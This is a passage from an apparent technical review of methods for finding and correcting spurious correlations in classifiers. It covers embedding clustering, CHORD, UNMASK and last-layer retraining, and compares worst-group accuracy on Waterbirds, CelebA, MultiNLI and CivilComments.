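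The choice of perturbation may also build in the assumption that spurious features are coarse. Kumar used a blur about a tenth as wide as the image, which removes fine detail but preserves colours and coarse shapes. A blurred forest still looks green, but a duck's bill may disappear. The network may then change its prediction because the background is the clearest evidence left, even if it never memorised the image. In that case, the test would work for coarse spurious features but could fail for a small watermark, which the blur would also remove. Kumar didn't test other blur sizes. Repeating the test with a perturbation that distorts colours but keeps fine detail would help to show whether the predictions change because of memorisation or because of what the blur leaves visible.

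### Finding images near the wrong class

*Let Samples Speak* finds the centre of each class by averaging its images' positions in a trained network's embedding. It assigns an image to the minority if the image lies closer to another class's centre than to that of its own class. For example, a waterbird on land may lie closer to the landbird centre.

The paper justifies this with a simple model in which each example has a core part $y$ and a spurious part $Ba$. Both $y$ and $a$ are +1 or −1, they agree in a fraction α of the examples, and $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The centre of class $y$ is then at $\big((2\alpha-1)By,\; y\big)$, and the centre of the other class is at the opposite point. Subtracting an example's squared distance to the other centre from its squared distance to its own gives

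$$-4\,\big[\,1+(2\alpha-1)B^2\,a\,y\,\big].$$

If this is positive, the example lies closer to the wrong centre. For aligned examples, $ay=1$ and the expression is always negative. For conflicting examples, $ay=-1$ and it is positive if and only if

$$B^2(2\alpha-1) > 1.$$

The paper calls this the "strong spurious assumption" and presents it as independent of the task, unlike the assumption that simple features are spurious. But it has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's condition for a network to learn the spurious feature first, $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$, with spurious strength $B^2$ and core strength 1. Clustering therefore still assumes that spurious features are easy to learn, but applies that assumption to the layout of the embedding instead of the order of learning.

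The method has a safeguard when the core feature is strong and always correct, because no example then lies near the wrong centre and the method changes nothing. But if a strong core feature is sometimes wrong, as shape is in the digits with flipped labels, the examples where it fails lie near the wrong centre and look like a minority.

After finding the minority, the method takes the midpoint between the minority and majority averages in each class. It then rescales the embedding to bring each class's images closer to that midpoint, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of minority and majority images. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, compared with 74.0% when the midpoints were calculated from random images instead of the inferred groups. According to the paper, the method may not suit weaker biases.

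### CHORD: candidates from other networks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, extend the clustering method. They argue that a spurious feature may be hard to see in one network's embedding but clear in another's. Their method, CHORD, separates proposing a bias from testing it:

1. Several existing networks, trained in different ways, each split every class by the distance rule. Each split is a candidate bias.
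2. For each candidate, CHORD learns a rescaling of the *target* network's embedding that shrinks the difference between the two parts. The target network is the one the developer wants to correct.
3. It keeps the images that were closer to the wrong class in the target network's embedding but move back to the right class after the rescaling.
4. It retrains the target network's last layer, taking half of each batch from these images.

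On CelebA, CHORD reached 84.3% worst-group accuracy using candidate splits from the target network alone, and 89.1% after adding splits from six other networks. Replacing those six networks' splits with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy to 75.3%, so the extra networks contributed useful information.

The test in step 3 partly protects against bad candidates. In a separate experiment with one extra network, a random split gave 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it. The network's real split gave 85.9% with or without the test.

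CHORD relies less on a single embedding but still makes the easy-to-learn assumption. Step 3 considers only images that the target network places near the wrong class, so the other networks can only select from the target network's apparent failures. The test also can't show that a feature is illegitimate. If webbed feet strongly influenced the target network, shrinking their effect could move a duck with hidden feet back to the waterbirds, and CHORD would then train the network to rely less on feet.

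Some experiments show that CHORD's gains aren't limited to one annotated attribute. On recordings of emotional speech, it improved worst-group accuracy for five ways of grouping the speakers by sex, race and age, raising the average from 59.6% to 67.0%. When Li and colleagues swapped the roles in CelebA, making gender the target and hair colour the spurious attribute, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 96.0%.

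The table shows the worst-group accuracies that they list for the standard datasets. DFR retrains the last layer on group-balanced data.

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| DFR | Yes | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| *Let Samples Speak* | No | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 82.0% |
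| CHORD | No | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 84.5% |

The last two methods use no group labels, but they learn their corrections from the validation images. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues did almost as well with randomly chosen held-out images, so CHORD's result there adds little evidence that it found the right groups. Its results on CelebA and MultiNLI are more convincing, since it beat random choice by about 9 and 10 points.

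Unlabelled validation data can thus partly replace group labels if people have collected the data in the right proportions. Jo and colleagues also ran POTER on Waterbirds without group labels, choosing its settings by average validation accuracy. They similarly suggest that this can work well when the validation data represent the test data.

### UNMASK: naming a pattern and editing it out

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, take a different approach for text. Instead of starting with a network's failures, they have a language model suggest what the spurious features might be:

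1. The language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, a further test checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
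4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second one checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.
5. The confirmed patterns define groups, and the developer can retrain the last layer on balanced groups or use another correction method.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including negation and overlapping words. The edits confirmed nine of them for the text network BERT and six for RoBERTa, another text network. The pattern that failed for both was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with contradictions in the data, but neither network relied on it, so a correlation in the data is not enough to show that a network uses a pattern.

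UNMASK comes closest to dropping the easy-to-learn assumption, and an experiment on film reviews tests this directly. Words such as "wonderful" are easy to learn and predict the label well, but they are legitimate evidence of a positive review. UNMASK was able to test 13 such patterns on two datasets and confirmed none as spurious. This makes sense because an edit that keeps a review positive has to replace "wonderful" with other praise, which should hardly change a good classifier's prediction.

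In place of the assumption, a language model judges which patterns the task requires and which edits preserve the label. Its judgement of edits is usually sound. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Its choice of patterns is more doubtful, since one of the ten patterns confirmed on CivilComments was derogatory language, which a filter for toxic comments should surely use.

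Six of the ten patterns contained words for demographic identities, and together they covered all eight identities that the annotators had marked except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on groups from nine of the patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ERM and a published 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a short rule, so it would miss a subtle difference in style or topic. It therefore still considers only simple features, but simplicity alone no longer makes a feature spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that an edit can change other properties of a text, and that they often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of any one pattern.

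### Would the labels be better spent on the last layer?

Pezeshki and colleagues object that a developer who has group labels for choosing the settings of a method such as JTT could instead use the same examples to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. DFR, which does this, averaged 81.5% in the comparison by Li and colleagues, against 77.4% for JTT. It also takes much less compute, since JTT requires training two full networks for each combination of settings.

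Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues explain why so little retraining can be enough in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks on Waterbirds by ERM and group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each on a group-balanced part of the validation set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and went from 90.6% to 90.0% for group DRO. The ERM network had represented the birds about as well as the group DRO network, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. On all six datasets, methods designed for the worst group improved on ERM by no more than one or two points after every network's last layer was retrained.

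The objection seems right for a developer with a reasonable number of group labels, and it is stronger still when the two features are about equally hard to learn. On Qiu and colleagues' two hardest datasets, retraining the last layer on balanced data worked fairly well, while groups inferred by JTT or SPARE didn't help.

With very few labels, the choice is less clear. With four groups, a balanced set can be at most four times the size of the smallest group. The 119 validation images that were enough for JTT on Waterbirds would give a balanced set of about 56, which is very little for fitting a layer that receives about 2,000 numbers per image. The reproducibility study warns that so few examples may not represent their groups. JTT may cope better because it uses the labelled images only to choose between settings, although having so few makes that selection unreliable too.

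Retraining the last layer also can't add information that the rest of the network has failed to learn. On MultiNLI, Li and colleagues list an improvement from 68.1% to 74.7% for last-layer retraining with human group labels, but Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining only BERT's last layer on their inferred groups lowered average accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Weighting the examples while training the whole network instead raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a test set designed to expose reliance on overlapping words.
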